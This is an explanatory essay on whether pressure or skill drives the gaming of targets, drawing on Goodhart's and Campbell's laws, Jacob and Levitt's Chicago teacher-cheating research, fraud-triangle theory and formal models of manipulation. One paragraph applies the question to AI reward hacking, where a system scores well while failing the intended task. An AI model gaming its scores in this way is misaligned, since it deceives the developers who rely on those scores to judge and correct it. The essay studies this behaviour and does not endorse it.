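# Pressure versus skill as the driver of test-score and target manipulation

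## What target manipulation is and why it matters who does it

Target manipulation, usually called gaming, means raising a measured result without the improvement that the result is meant to show. A target is a level of some measured quantity that a person or organisation must reach to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, such as a pass rate, a maximum waiting time or a production quota. Researchers have documented gaming in schools, hospitals, police departments and state-owned factories. It is harder to say who does it. It may be the most skilled people, who can change the number easily and get away with it, or those under the most pressure, who see no honest way to reach the target.

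Multiple-choice tests show the mechanism at its simplest. In Chicago's elementary schools in the 1990s, pupils marked their answers on machine-scanned sheets, and their scores depended only on the number of correct answers. Before the sheets left the school, teachers or administrators erased stray pencil marks and darkened faint answers, which gave them an opportunity to change wrong answers to right ones. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt printed the answers from one classroom where they suspected this kind of cheating. Many of the pupils had identical answers to a run of consecutive questions. The class average rose from 4.1 to 5.8 in a year, with one point representing a year of schooling, then fell to 5.5 the next year. One pupil scored 4.3, then 5.6, then 4.3 again.

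In an ordinary classroom that took the same test, the average rose from 4.2 to 5.1 to 6.0. The suspect class was well ahead of it on test day and behind it a year later. Altering an answer sheet changes a pupil's score but not what the pupil knows, so the gain doesn't carry over to the next test unless next year's teacher cheats too. A gifted teacher can also produce a sudden jump, but much of that gain should last. Luck can also produce a jump followed by a fall, so Jacob and Levitt looked for suspicious answers as well as suspicious scores.

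### Why a number stands in for the thing itself

Economists call whoever sets a target the principal, and whoever has to meet it the agent. A school district wants children to learn, but it cannot observe every lesson or measure learning directly. So it relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the principal wants. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, describe this as indirect control, in which the principal specifies the desired measurable results in advance, someone monitors performance against them, and consequences follow. They accept that any complex system needs this kind of control, but they worry that it relies on synecdoche, taking a part for the whole, and that some of what matters in a hospital has no usable data.

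Test scores can have large consequences for teachers. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003), teachers in California schools with big score gains could receive merit pay of up to $25,000. In other states, entire school staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of dismal results.

A proxy often works well until someone attaches consequences to it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to use measures of the money supply to guide policy because these had tracked the wider economy in the past. By Goodhart's later account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), some weakening of those relationships was to be expected after the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74, but the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the measures that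 the banks had picked as targets. Goodhart's law, which he meant as a throwaway line, is that a statistical pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A University of Cambridge page on the law says this happens in the monetary case because financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset.

The American social psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea by studying government programmes. Campbell's law, from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. Campbell counted these as two laws, and they describe separate harms, since the number stops being informative and the work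 behind it also gets worse.

Campbell called the evidence mostly anecdotal, but he gave a good example from Chicago, where elaborate precautions surrounded vote counting and almost none surrounded the census. People still distrusted the vote and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while hardly anyone had used the census figures to make decisions.

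Test scores follow the same pattern. Campbell thought they may well be valuable indicators of achievement under normal teaching, but lose that value once they become the goal of the teaching. Testing specialists have since turned this into a methodological rule. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) credits Koretz and Hamilton with showing that validity evidence gathered when little was at stake is not enough to justify using a test for accountability.

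### From better work to false records

A rising number is not by itself a sign that anyone has manipulated it, because some of the response to a target is what the principal hoped for. Teachers, for example, can teach better. Bevan and Hood report a National Audit Office finding that when English emergency departments came under a rule that patients should spend no more than four hours there, long stays fell even though more people were using the service, and patients were more satisfied. They also grant that the Soviet Union industrialised a backward economy under a system of production targets.

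Neglect is less benign. The measured outcome may really improve, but the effort is taken from something nobody measures. Jacob and Levitt note that teachers under test-based accountability have shifted time away from untested subjects. Soviet factories met quotas for quantity and let quality decline. In Bevan and Hood's most serious example, an eye clinic at a major English hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and that count is probably too low. Bevan and Hood class such conduct as gaming, but there is a case for treating it separately, because the clinic's new patients really were seen sooner.

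Lawful gaming improves a number without improving what it stands for, while staying within the letter of the rules. A school can place more of its weak pupils in special education, where their scores may not count towards the official result. English hospitals had a target for moving emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and one response was to put the trolleys in hallways and call them beds. Campbell, drawing on studies of Soviet industry, describes plants that made only their heaviest products when planners judged them by weight, so that a nail factory made the largest nails. When planners counted items instead, the factory had an incentive to make the smallest nails. If they went by monetary value, a plant would stick to a single product to avoid stopping to retool.

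Falsification is gaming a target with false records, such as altered answer sheets or a factory manager's reports of output that was never made. In the health service, the National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The adjustments ranged from junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure to apparently deliberate misstatement. A false record therefore does not prove an intention to deceive, although a pattern of them may.

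Lawful gaming is not always easy to distinguish from falsification. An early American experiment with payment by results, in Texarkana, paid private contractors according to individual pupils' test gains. The contractors taught pupils the answers to specific questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, which was technically true, but most people still thought it a scandal. Jacob and Levitt found a milder case in Chicago, where almost every answer sheet in many classrooms ended in a long run of the same letter, apparently because teachers had filled in the blanks or told pupils to. They did not count this as cheating, partly because a teacher could call it sensible test-taking advice.

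### Skill or pressure

Goodhart's and Campbell's laws concern what happens to a number. They leave open whose conduct spoils it, and there are two main hypotheses.

The skill hypothesis holds that gaming requires ability and increases with it. Someone has to notice that the measure differs from the goal, find a way to exploit the difference, and avoid getting caught. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) rank ways of altering answer sheets by how much skill they show. The crudest teacher changes the same block of consecutive questions for many pupils, which is quick but leaves an obvious trace. A slightly more careful teacher picks questions that are not next to each other. An even cleverer one changes only a few answers per pupil, and never the same ones across pupils. If these differences matter, more able people gain more from gaming at less risk, so we would expect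 them to do more of it. Goodhart's banks fit this hypothesis reasonably well, since devising a new financial asset takes some expertise.

The pressure hypothesis holds that agents game a target when they cannot meet it honestly and are afraid to miss it. Agents who are about to fail have much more to gain from a false record than agents who would pass anyway, who would risk their reputations for little benefit. For example, Jacob and Levitt identified classrooms with very suspicious answers but no unusual rise in scores, a pattern they thought consistent with a bad teacher who had failed to teach the class and was trying to hide it. Changing answers with a pencil takes little skill, so a lack of it would not stop such a teacher.

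The hypotheses conflict most when agents of differing ability face the same target. Gaming should be most common among the able if skill drives it, and among those who are struggling if pressure does. Both hypotheses could be partly right, in part because doing the work well and manipulating the measure take different skills, and pressure comes in several forms. Bevan and Hood expect the extent of gaming to depend on a mixture of motive and opportunity, which is compatible with both hypotheses.

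A single case seldom shows whether pressure or skill drove the manipulation. *To Catch a Cheat*, Jacob and Levitt's article in Education Next, describes the Costano School in East Palo Alto, California, which won national recognition in 2000 as one of the few schools with many poor and minority pupils that did well on state exams. Two years later, 11 former pupils told a newspaper that teachers had given them improper help, a former teacher said that an administrator had encouraged cheating, and the answer sheets showed an unusual number of erasures from wrong to right. This could be the work of capable staff who knew how to produce a result, or of a school that could not have reached the same scores honestly. Clumsy gaming is also easier to catch than skilled gaming, so known cases would overrepresent clumsy offenders even if skilled people gamed just as often.

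Character also matters. Bevan and Hood sort service providers into "saints", who report their own failures; "honest triers", who neither volunteer nor hide their failures; "reactive gamers", who broadly share the principal's goals but will game if they have a reason and an opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who reject the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. They think the proportion of people in each group can change. When honest people see others prosper by gaming, they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and some start gaming too. So even if character explains a good deal at any one time, we still need to explain what makes people move from one group to another.

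People who design targets need to know whether pressure or skill drives gaming, because the remedies differ. If pressure drives it, harder targets or stiffer penalties will lead the weakest performers to game more, and the false results will hide the schools or hospitals that the target was supposed to expose. Reachable targets, milder penalties and help for those who are behind would then do more good than more sophisticated audits. If skill drives it, the best reported results are the most suspect, and hiring more capable staff could increase gaming. The remedy then is to protect the measure, for instance with outside examiners or unannounced inspections. Some safeguards would help in either case, but inspectors still have to decide where to look. In spring 2002 Chicago had the budget to retest at most 120 classrooms, while Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating took place in roughly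 200 a year.

AI researchers ask the same question because developers train and judge AI systems by scores, and a system can score well while failing the task the score is meant to measure. This is known as reward hacking. More capable systems should do more of it if gaming grows with skill, but should have less occasion to if gaming comes from falling short.

Much of the human evidence comes from four settings. Chicago's public schools attached serious consequences to test results from 1996, and Jacob and Levitt had pupils' answers to each question from before and after the change. In Atlanta's public schools, educators inflated pupils' test scores, and the scandal raises the issue of pressure that comes as orders from superiors. English hospitals in the early 2000s received published star ratings, and managers could lose their jobs over poor ones, a regime Bevan and Hood call "targets and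 terror". Soviet enterprises had production targets for some 60 years, and planners tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output.

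## Kinds of pressure, kinds of skill and a model that separates them

"Pressure" and "skill" can each mean several things. A teacher may feel under pressure because her class is far behind, because her job depends on the result, or because the head has told her to fix it, and any of these can occur without the others. "Skilled" might describe someone who teaches well, someone who fakes results well, or someone who has access to the answer sheets. A finding that gaming rises with "pressure" or "skill" is hard to interpret until we know which of these the researcher measured.

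### Shortfall, stakes and orders

Shortfall is the distance between what an agent can achieve honestly and the target. It is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. A gifted teacher whose pupils arrive two years behind might get a year and a half of progress out of them in one year, which is exceptional, and still miss a target set at grade level. A mediocre colleague in a richer district, whose pupils arrive ahead of their grade, might meet that target without trying. So if low-scoring schools cheat more, shortfall probably matters, but worse teachers don't necessarily cheat more.

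Stakes are the size of the reward for meeting a target or of the penalty for missing it. A hospital with very long waits has a large shortfall, but the stakes are close to zero if nobody publishes the figure or loses a job over it. A school that is sure to pass has no shortfall, but it may receive a large bonus for passing. If the district has already decided to close a school, the staff have little reason to cheat, because passing the test would not save anyone's job. Most observers would still say the school was under enormous pressure, because its scores are terrible and its staff are miserable.

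Orders are pressure from superiors who demand the result or punish those who won't help fake it. They can affect people who have no target of their own. A school secretary told by the head to rub out wrong answers has no class, bonus or shortfall, and may do it only because the head can make life difficult. The boundary between orders and stakes blurs when a head announces that scores must reach 70% and doesn't want to hear how. She hasn't asked anyone to cheat, but this still seems closer to an order, because the threat comes from someone who can single people out and who has made it clear that she won't accept an honest explanation for missing the target. Orders can differ between schools, while stakes written into a rule are the same for every school under that rule.

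### Task ability, gaming ability and access

Task ability is how well an agent does the work that the target is supposed to measure. Gaming ability is how easily and safely it can change the measured result without doing that work. An agent can have either ability without the other. For example, a poor teacher who understands statistics may know how to spread altered answers so that no pattern shows.

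Test preparation is harder to classify. Suppose a tutor drills pupils to eliminate implausible options and guess among the rest. If the test is meant to measure how much mathematics they know, the tutor is good at gaming. If a university uses it to predict who will cope with its own exams, the same drill may be real preparation. Whether the drill counts as gaming depends on what the principal wants to know, and can't be determined from the test score alone.

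Access is the opportunity to alter the measure, and it can make almost anyone look skilled at gaming. A testing coordinator who keeps the answer sheets overnight can raise a whole school's results by changing answers. Even a very clever teacher can't do that if outside staff collect the sheets. Access often comes with seniority, and organisations tend to promote able people, so if senior staff game more, the reason may be their access to the papers rather than greater skill. Someone may also use gaming ability to get access, for example by talking a colleague into handing over the storeroom key, but a data set is unlikely to record it that way.

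### The fraud triangle and the fraud diamond

Auditors and fraud investigators have worked with a similar list for decades. In the 1940s the American criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed embezzlers in prison, looking for common themes. As Moore and Pope (2026) recount in *The Political Dimension in White Collar Crime and Financial Crises*, the embezzlers had a problem they felt unable to share, saw that they could solve it by abusing a position of trust, and told themselves things that kept the guilt away. Later writers turned this into the fraud triangle of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, a name Cressey apparently never used. The three elements entered US auditing standards after the Enron scandal. Tickner and Button (2021), in *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle*, put the number of studies and papers that refer to the triangle at 8,584.

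In 2004 Wolfe and Hermanson added a fourth element, capability, which turns the triangle into a diamond. Suppose two bookkeepers have the same debts, the same unsupervised access to the accounts and the same excuse for stealing. The triangle gives no reason to suspect one more than the other, but under the diamond we would suspect the one who understands the accounts well enough to hide the theft. The diamond therefore includes part of the skill hypothesis, although it keeps pressure as an ingredient.

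Opportunity corresponds roughly to access, and capability to gaming ability. Pressure covers shortfall, stakes and orders without distinguishing them. Cressey's unshareable problem is closest to a shortfall that the person can't ask for help in closing. Rationalisation is best thought of as lowering a person's reluctance to game, more so for people who find excuses easily. Task ability has no clear place in either scheme, which is a serious gap if we want to know whether better performers game more or less.

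Moore and Pope cite a 2020 review by Homer in which 32 of 33 studies supported at least one element of the triangle and 27 supported all three. This is a fairly weak test, because nearly every fraudster wanted something, could get at it and had some way to justify it. Moore and Pope consider it very much an open question whether a model that describes past frauds so well can predict new ones. Other writers have since added arrogance and collusion, but the longer list still doesn't specify how much of one ingredient makes up for a lack of another. An older, competing theory, from the sociologist Edwin Sutherland, holds that people learn crime from those around them. On that view, someone might start cheating by copying colleagues, without any particular pressure.

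### A model with a fixed target

A small model makes the trade-offs explicit. An agent gains B by reaching a target T, where B can be a reward or a penalty avoided. Its honest score is h. It can close the gap by gaming, at a cost of (T − h)²/s, where s is its gaming ability. Because of the square, each extra point is harder to fake than the last, and a gap twice as wide costs four times as much. Gaming is worthwhile if the cost is no more than the gain:

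(T − h)²/s ≤ B, or equivalently T − h ≤ √(sB).

So the agent games when the gap is positive and at most √(sB). The shortfall is T − h, and the stakes are B. With B = 100 and s = 1, the limit is 10 points. An agent who is 8 points short pays 64 to gain 100 and comes out ahead, while one who is 15 points short would have to pay 225 and doesn't bother. Here is what five agents do when the target is 60:

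| Honest score | Gap | B = 100, s = 1 | B = 100, s = 4 | B = 400, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | none | no need | no need | no need |
| 58 | 2 | games | games | games |
| 52 | 8 | games | games | games |
| 45 | 15 | gives up | games | games |
| 35 | 25 | gives up | gives up | gives up |

Quadrupling either gaming ability or the stakes raises the limit from 10 points to 20, so the last two columns are identical. Someone who sees only who gamed, and by how much, can't tell whether the agents were good at faking or had a lot to gain. The cost of gaming would distinguish the two, since the agent with a score of 45 spends about 56 if it is more skilled and 225 if it faces higher stakes, but agents don't disclose their costs. To separate skill from stakes, a researcher needs to compare agents who face the same stakes but differ in skill, or follow the same agents through a change in the stakes.

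Gaming in this model is concentrated among agents just below the target. The strongest agents pass honestly, and the weakest give up because they are too far below the target for faking a pass to be worth it. As task ability increases, gaming therefore rises and then falls, which neither hypothesis predicts in its simple form. A study of only very weak schools could correctly find that the better ones cheat more, while a study of average and strong schools could correctly find the opposite.

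Let B be 100 again, but suppose agents differ in gaming skill, with s = 1 for half of them and s = 4 for the other half. All agents who miss the target by up to 10 points game their results. Between 10 and 20 points below it, only the more skilled half do, and beyond that nobody does. The share of agents who game falls with distance from the target, but those who game from more than 10 points below are all skilled. A very large manipulation may therefore be evidence of skill even when the motive was a shortfall.

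How well this applies to real cases depends on how hard faking is, which the model assumes. If the hard part is deciding to open the box of answer sheets, and each further erasure adds little difficulty, even the weakest agent can fake enough to reach the line. Lawful gaming probably gets harder more quickly, because a school can reclassify only so many pupils before it runs out of plausible candidates, so hopeless cases would probably give up on it sooner than on falsification. The line may also move, as it does in a contest, where leaders and laggards have different incentives.

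The model can include orders and access with small changes. If a superior will impose a penalty P on anyone who refuses to help, the limit becomes √(s(B + P)). With s = 1, an employee who gains nothing from the target (B = 0) but faces a penalty of 100 for refusing will still fake up to 10 points. Without access, s is zero, so no reward or threat will lead the employee to fake any points.

### Gaming without a shortfall

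The model so far treats the honest score as effortless. In most jobs people can do better by working harder, so they can choose between working and faking. Let a be task ability, and suppose that gaining e points by honest work costs e²/a, while faking f points costs f²/s as before.

Suppose an agent would score 52 without extra effort and faces a target of 60, with a = 3 and B = 100. Closing the 8-point gap by honest work alone costs 64/3, or about 21. The agent has no shortfall, because it can reach the target honestly with a net gain of about 79.

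The agent can lower its total cost further by mixing the two methods, because the first few points cost the least under either one. The total is lowest when the agent splits the gap in proportion to the two abilities, faking a share of s/(a + s) and earning the rest. If s = 1, it earns 6 points and fakes 2, at a total cost of 16. If s = 9, it earns 2 and fakes 6, and the total cost falls to about 5.

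For most people, gaming also carries some risk and guilt, however few points they fake. Suppose this fixed burden is 10. The agent with s = 1 stays honest because faking would save it only about 5, while the agent with s = 9 games because faking would save it 16. Both face the same target and reward, and both would need the same effort to meet the target honestly, so they differ only in how easily they can fake. This is the clearest way skill could drive gaming on its own.

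Higher task ability instead reduces the incentive to game. If a rises from 3 to 12, honest work costs only about 5, so even the skilled gamer can't save enough to cover the flat cost of 10. This holds only if the target stays fixed, since a target that rises with ability would restore that incentive.

The two motives should lead to different results after a crackdown. If inspectors make faking impossible, an agent with a real shortfall will miss the target, while one who gamed for convenience will work harder and still meet it. A sharp fall in scores after security is tightened is therefore some evidence of a shortfall, although scores may also fall because staff have got out of the habit of doing the work.

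### Muddled information

Many rewards have no single cutoff. A higher test score helps a university applicant at every level, and a higher search ranking always helps a website, so even the strongest agents have a reason to raise their numbers. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses such cases with agents who differ in two ways. Each agent has a natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and a gaming ability, which is how easily it can raise the action above that level. An observer who wants to know the natural action sees a single number that depends on both.

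In a follow-up, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a version simple enough to work by hand. Call the natural action η and gaming ability γ. The reward rises by β for each point of observed score, and raising the score by b points costs b²/(2mγ), where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. The agent keeps going until one more point costs as much as it brings in, which happens at b = mβγ. The observed score is then

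x = η + mβγ.

Suppose one applicant has a natural score of 60 and a gaming ability of 5, and another has 55 and 15. When nothing depends on the score, they get 60 and 55. With mβ at 0.4 they get 62 and 61. With mβ at 1 they get 65 and 70, so the applicant with the lower natural score comes out ahead, although neither has fallen short of a target.

The same thing happens across a population. If natural quality and gaming ability vary by the same amount and are unrelated, the share of the variation in scores that reflects natural quality is 1/(1 + (mβ)²). That share is 100% when mβ is zero, 80% at 0.5, 50% at 1 and 20% at 2. Gaming ability accounts for the rest. Frankel and Kartik's main result in *Muddled Information* generalizes this. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural quality.

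Differences in gaming ability cause the damage. If everyone were equally good at gaming, everyone would add the same number of points, and an observer who understood this could subtract them.

In these models, the best gamers move their scores the most and nobody has a shortfall. This supports the skill hypothesis less than it first seems to, because gaming ability here includes more than skill. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use the term to cover manipulation skill, private gain from a better result and willingness to cheat. These can't be separated mathematically. An agent who finds manipulation easy and an agent who badly wants the prize choose the same score, just as s and B were interchangeable in the model with a fixed target. A desperate applicant with no particular talent for gaming can therefore have a high γ.

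The theory also doesn't settle whether people who are good at gaming a measure are good at the work it is meant to measure. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that online sellers who pay for fake reviews also cut corners on their products, in which case the two abilities would be negatively related. For school tests they expect the opposite, because richer families can pay for both better schooling and more test preparation. They advise whoever uses the scores to rely on them less than the data seem to justify. In one worked example, a decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the right weight to put on the scores and adjusting to it settles at about 0.68. Decisions would be more accurate at about 0.59, because a lower weight gives agents less reason to manipulate.

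*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies what happened when the stakes of Brazil's national ENEM exam rose. The exam began in 1998 to inform the public about high schools. From 2009, the federal universities gradually dropped their own entrance exams and adopted it, and the study uses the differences in when they did so. Many final-year pupils took the ENEM even where local universities had not yet adopted it, and most Brazilians go to college near home. The exam therefore mattered little to the pupils taking it in some states, while similar pupils elsewhere needed it to get into the most selective universities in their state.

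When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public school pupils widened by roughly 10%, with especially large gains at private schools whose curriculum was built around test preparation. This is roughly what the theory predicts. But the scores also became better at predicting who would stay in college and graduate, with correlations rising by roughly 10–30%. The correlations rose even among students on the same college programmes, so higher scorers getting into better programmes doesn't fully explain the change. Private school pupils improved across a wide range of skills, and tended to improve more on the skills that best predicted success at college.

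The Brazilian result challenges the habit of counting all test preparation as gaming, since much of the preparation there seems to have been real learning or a sign of the diligence that college requires. It does not refute Frankel and Kartik. A university wants to know who will do well there, and those may not be the students who do well on an exam that doesn't matter to them. Frankel and Kartik also note that their advice can reverse if the decision-maker values what they call gaming ability. The finding does not extend to falsification, because pupils learn nothing from a forged answer sheet.

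### What a sample of caught cheats can show

In the models we can see everyone who games the target. Real studies often have to start with the people who got caught, who tend to be the clumsy ones, and the resulting distortion is known as detection bias. Suppose 200 skilled agents and 100 clumsy ones game a target, and auditors catch 10% of the skilled and 40% of the clumsy. The auditors end up with 20 skilled cases and 40 clumsy ones, so two thirds of the cheats they catch are clumsy, compared with one third of all cheats.

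Cressey's embezzlers were all in prison, and Moore and Pope report that Marquart and Thompson criticized the findings as skewed for this reason. If people who steal in desperation plan less and get caught more, pressure would come up often in prison interviews whatever its role in embezzlement generally. In the 1940s, Sutherland raised a similar problem with crime statistics. Official figures made poor people look like the main offenders, but powerful people had more opportunities to do harm and often went unpunished. That bias came from position and influence, so it would have existed even if the powerful were no cleverer than anyone else.

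Interviews with offenders also lack a comparison group. Many people have money troubles they can't talk about and access to their employer's accounts, yet never steal anything. To find out whether pressure makes fraud more likely, we need to know how many people under similar pressure stayed honest. We can't learn that from offenders, even if we interview every one of them.

Researchers can still learn about the role of skill from cheats who were caught. If many of them were clumsy, gaming doesn't require much skill. Finding skilled cheats often is strong evidence that skill matters, because they are better at hiding. With known detection rates, researchers could also correct the totals, since 20 skilled cheats caught at a 10% rate would imply 200 in all. But researchers seldom know those rates, because calculating them requires knowing how many cheats escaped. Screening every classroom for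 suspicious answers, as Jacob and Levitt did in Chicago, avoids relying on confessions and complaints, but it can still miss teachers who leave few traces.

Detected cases can also overrepresent skilled manipulators, because large fakes are easier to notice than small ones and, when stakes are equal, only skilled agents find the largest ones worth attempting. A clumsy teacher who adds 3 points may escape attention while a skilled one who adds 18 ends up in the newspaper. The mix of detected cases therefore depends on how they came to light. Investigators who start from eraser marks will tend to find clumsy manipulators, while those who start from implausibly good results may well find skilled ones.

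## Teacher cheating in Chicago and the effect of falling short

Chicago's school district raised the stakes of its tests in 1996, mainly for weak pupils and weak schools. Jacob and Levitt screened nearly every classroom for cheating both before and after the change, so their study is a better test than most scandals of whether pressure or skill drives manipulation.

Chicago's pupils took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, each May. Before 1996, teachers and parents mostly used the results to see how a child was doing. A new chief executive, Paul Vallas, then introduced two rules. The first put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils scored at or above the national norm in reading. If a school on probation didn't improve enough, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign all its staff.

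The second rule ended social promotion, the practice of moving pupils up a grade whatever they had learned. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades now needed minimum scores in reading and maths to move up. In 1997 a third grader needed a score of 2.8. The national average at that point in the year was 3.8, so a pupil could be a full year behind and still pass. The minimums were roughly at the 20th percentile nationally. Pupils who missed them had to attend summer school and resit the tests, and about 20% of third graders repeated the year.

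These stakes were milder for teachers than they sound. The district closed no elementary schools under the probation rule in the years studied, and the promotion rule didn't directly affect anyone's pay or job. Still, teachers and administrators told Jacob and Levitt that they badly wanted to avoid probation.

### How the method works

The data include each pupil's answer to every question on a reading test and three maths tests, for grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000. They cover over 40,000 classroom-years and over 700,000 pupil-years. Jacob and Levitt didn't have the answer sheets, so they couldn't look for erasures, or tell a teacher who altered answers from one who read them out during the test. They also didn't know who taught each class.

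They looked for two signs of cheating. One was a large gain followed by a small one. They ranked each class's average gain against all others in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and did the same for those pupils' gain the next year. If the two ranks are r₁ and r₂, the class scores

r₁² + (1 − r₂)².

A class at the 50th percentile in both years scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If a very good teacher takes a class to the 95th percentile and the pupils make ordinary progress the next year, the class scores about 1.15. A class that falls from the 95th percentile to the 10th scores about 1.71.

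The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, which they assessed with four measures. For the first, they used pupils' past and future scores and backgrounds to estimate how likely each pupil was to choose A, B, C or D on each question. They then searched each class for the block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was least likely to arise by chance. If five pupils gave the same answers to four questions in a row, and each of those answers had a 30% chance, the probability of the block would be 0.3²⁰, or about 1 in 29 billion. This calculation wrongly treats the answers as independent, but the figures served only to rank classrooms.

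The second measure is how similar a class's answers are across the whole test, with more weight on surprising answers. The third is how much that similarity varies from question to question, since a teacher who alters the answers to a few questions leaves the rest as they were.

The fourth measure compares each pupil with everyone else in the city who got the same total score. Suppose 90% of those pupils got an easy question right and 20% got a hard one right. A pupil who gets the easy one right and the hard one wrong adds 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 to the measure, while a pupil who does the reverse adds 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45. If many pupils in a class miss easy questions and get hard ones right, somebody may have helped them with the hard ones. Jacob and Levitt ranked the classes on each of the four measures, then added up each class's squared ranks.

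Neither suspicious answers nor score swings prove much alone, because a class may have a lucky day or its teacher may have spent months on fractions. The method therefore depends on how often the two occur together. Across most classrooms they were almost unrelated. Among classes between the 50th and 75th percentiles for suspicious answers, 3.8% were in the top 5% for score swings. Among classes in the same range for score swings, 2.6% were in the top 5% for suspicious answers. If those rates held everywhere, only about 0.1% of classes (0.038 × 0.026) would be in the top 5% on both.

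The actual figure was more than ten times higher, because large score swings were far more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Cheating produces both large swings and suspicious answers, so Jacob and Levitt counted the excess as cheating. Depending on the cutoffs they used, the excess was between 1.1% and 2.1% of classrooms on any one test, and between 3.4% and 5.6% on at least one of the four tests. Their main estimate is that cheating occurs in 4 to 5% of classrooms a year.

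The method assumes that honest causes don't make both signs extreme in the same class. It found no cheating when the researchers shuffled pupils into imaginary classes. That rules out a statistical artefact, but shuffling also breaks up any honest effect of sharing a teacher, so other checks were needed. The most suspicious questions in suspect classes were no more likely than elsewhere to test the same skill, which counts against the explanation that teachers had favoured a topic. Pupils who belonged to a suspicious block of answers one year were hardly more likely to belong to one the next (a correlation of about 0.01), which counts against pupils copying. Among classes with very large gains, those with unsuspicious answers kept 81% of the extra gain a year later, while those with the most suspicious answers kept 13%.

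### The 2002 retest

The best evidence for the method came in spring 2002, when Arne Duncan, by then the head of the district, invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for a retest. The following year's scores didn't exist yet, so they had to rely on that year's gains and answers. Three to four weeks after the official exam, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets closely.

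They picked 51 classes with large gains and suspicious answers as the most likely cases of cheating. Another 21 had suspicious answers but no unusual gain, and they labelled these "bad teachers suspected of cheating". For comparison, they added 17 classes with large gains and no suspicious answers, labelled "good teachers", and 24 chosen at random. The last four were classes that anonymous callers had accused of cheating. The table shows average gains since spring 2001, in points on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

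| Group | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest cheats | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| "Bad teachers" | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| "Good teachers" | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes most likely to have cheated lost 16.2 points in reading on the retest, more than a year's progress, while the classes of "good teachers" lost nothing. Lack of effort explains little of the fall, because pupils in the randomly chosen classes also knew that the retest didn't count and lost only 2.3 points. The fourth measure of suspicious answers, getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong, predicted the losses best. Being in the top 1% on this measure was associated with a fall of about 10 points, roughly as much as the other three measures combined. Blocks of identical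 answers were a fairly weak predictor.

The district investigated 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a year's progress on average. The Chicago Maroon later reported that the district had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. Until then, Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in a decade of the district disciplining anyone for cheating. They wrote in Education Next that preliminary results from 2003 suggested a decline in cheating.

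### Who cheated

Classes one standard deviation below average in the previous year's scores were 23% more likely to cheat than average classes. Jacob and Levitt flagged 1.1% of classrooms on a given test under their strictest definition of cheating. After 1996, one of two new rules raised that rate by 0.43 percentage points in classes one standard deviation below average, and the other raised it by 0.65. Neither rule had a significant effect in classes one standard deviation above average.

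Jacob and Levitt attribute the larger increase in cheating to the promotion rule, but their regression coefficients imply that it came from probation. An early account of the research in The Chicago Reporter also reported that probation increased cheating and that the policy of holding pupils back had no effect.

This is roughly what the fixed-target model predicts, since in that model higher stakes matter only to agents who fall short. Gaming ability alone can't easily explain the pattern, because teachers of weak classes had no obvious reason to become better at cheating in 1996. The pattern also held when Jacob and Levitt compared classes within the same school and year. They assumed that the effect of the reforms changed linearly with achievement, so they didn't test the model's other prediction, that agents with the least chance of reaching the target give up.

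The choice of pupils gives some indirect evidence on that. Within cheating classrooms, teachers were about 6 percentage points more likely to cheat for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally than for pupils in the top half. They didn't significantly favour the bottom quartile. The probation rule rewarded a school for each pupil who reached the national norm, and a pupil at the 40th percentile needed a much smaller score increase to reach it than one at the 10th.

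The promotion rule fits less well. Its cutoff was near the 20th percentile, so it should have given teachers a reason to cheat for some of the weakest pupils. Teachers also seem to have tended to cheat for stronger pupils before the reforms, though the evidence that this changed is only borderline. Teachers cheated less for pupils whose scores the district excluded from its official results.

Opportunity also mattered. Classes that mixed two grades were 65% less likely to cheat, probably because the two grades sat different tests and a teacher would have needed two sets of answers. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. But only third-grade teachers did that, because the others swapped classes, so the difference may come from something else about third grade. Cheating was rarest on the second maths test, perhaps because its answers were in the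 middle of the sheet, where they were harder to alter quickly, or because pupils found that test fairly easy.

Cheating appears to have been less common in schools whose teachers had attended more prestigious colleges, and more common in schools with younger teachers. The rate was about 0.2 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in college prestige, and about 0.16 percentage points higher for each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of teachers under 30.

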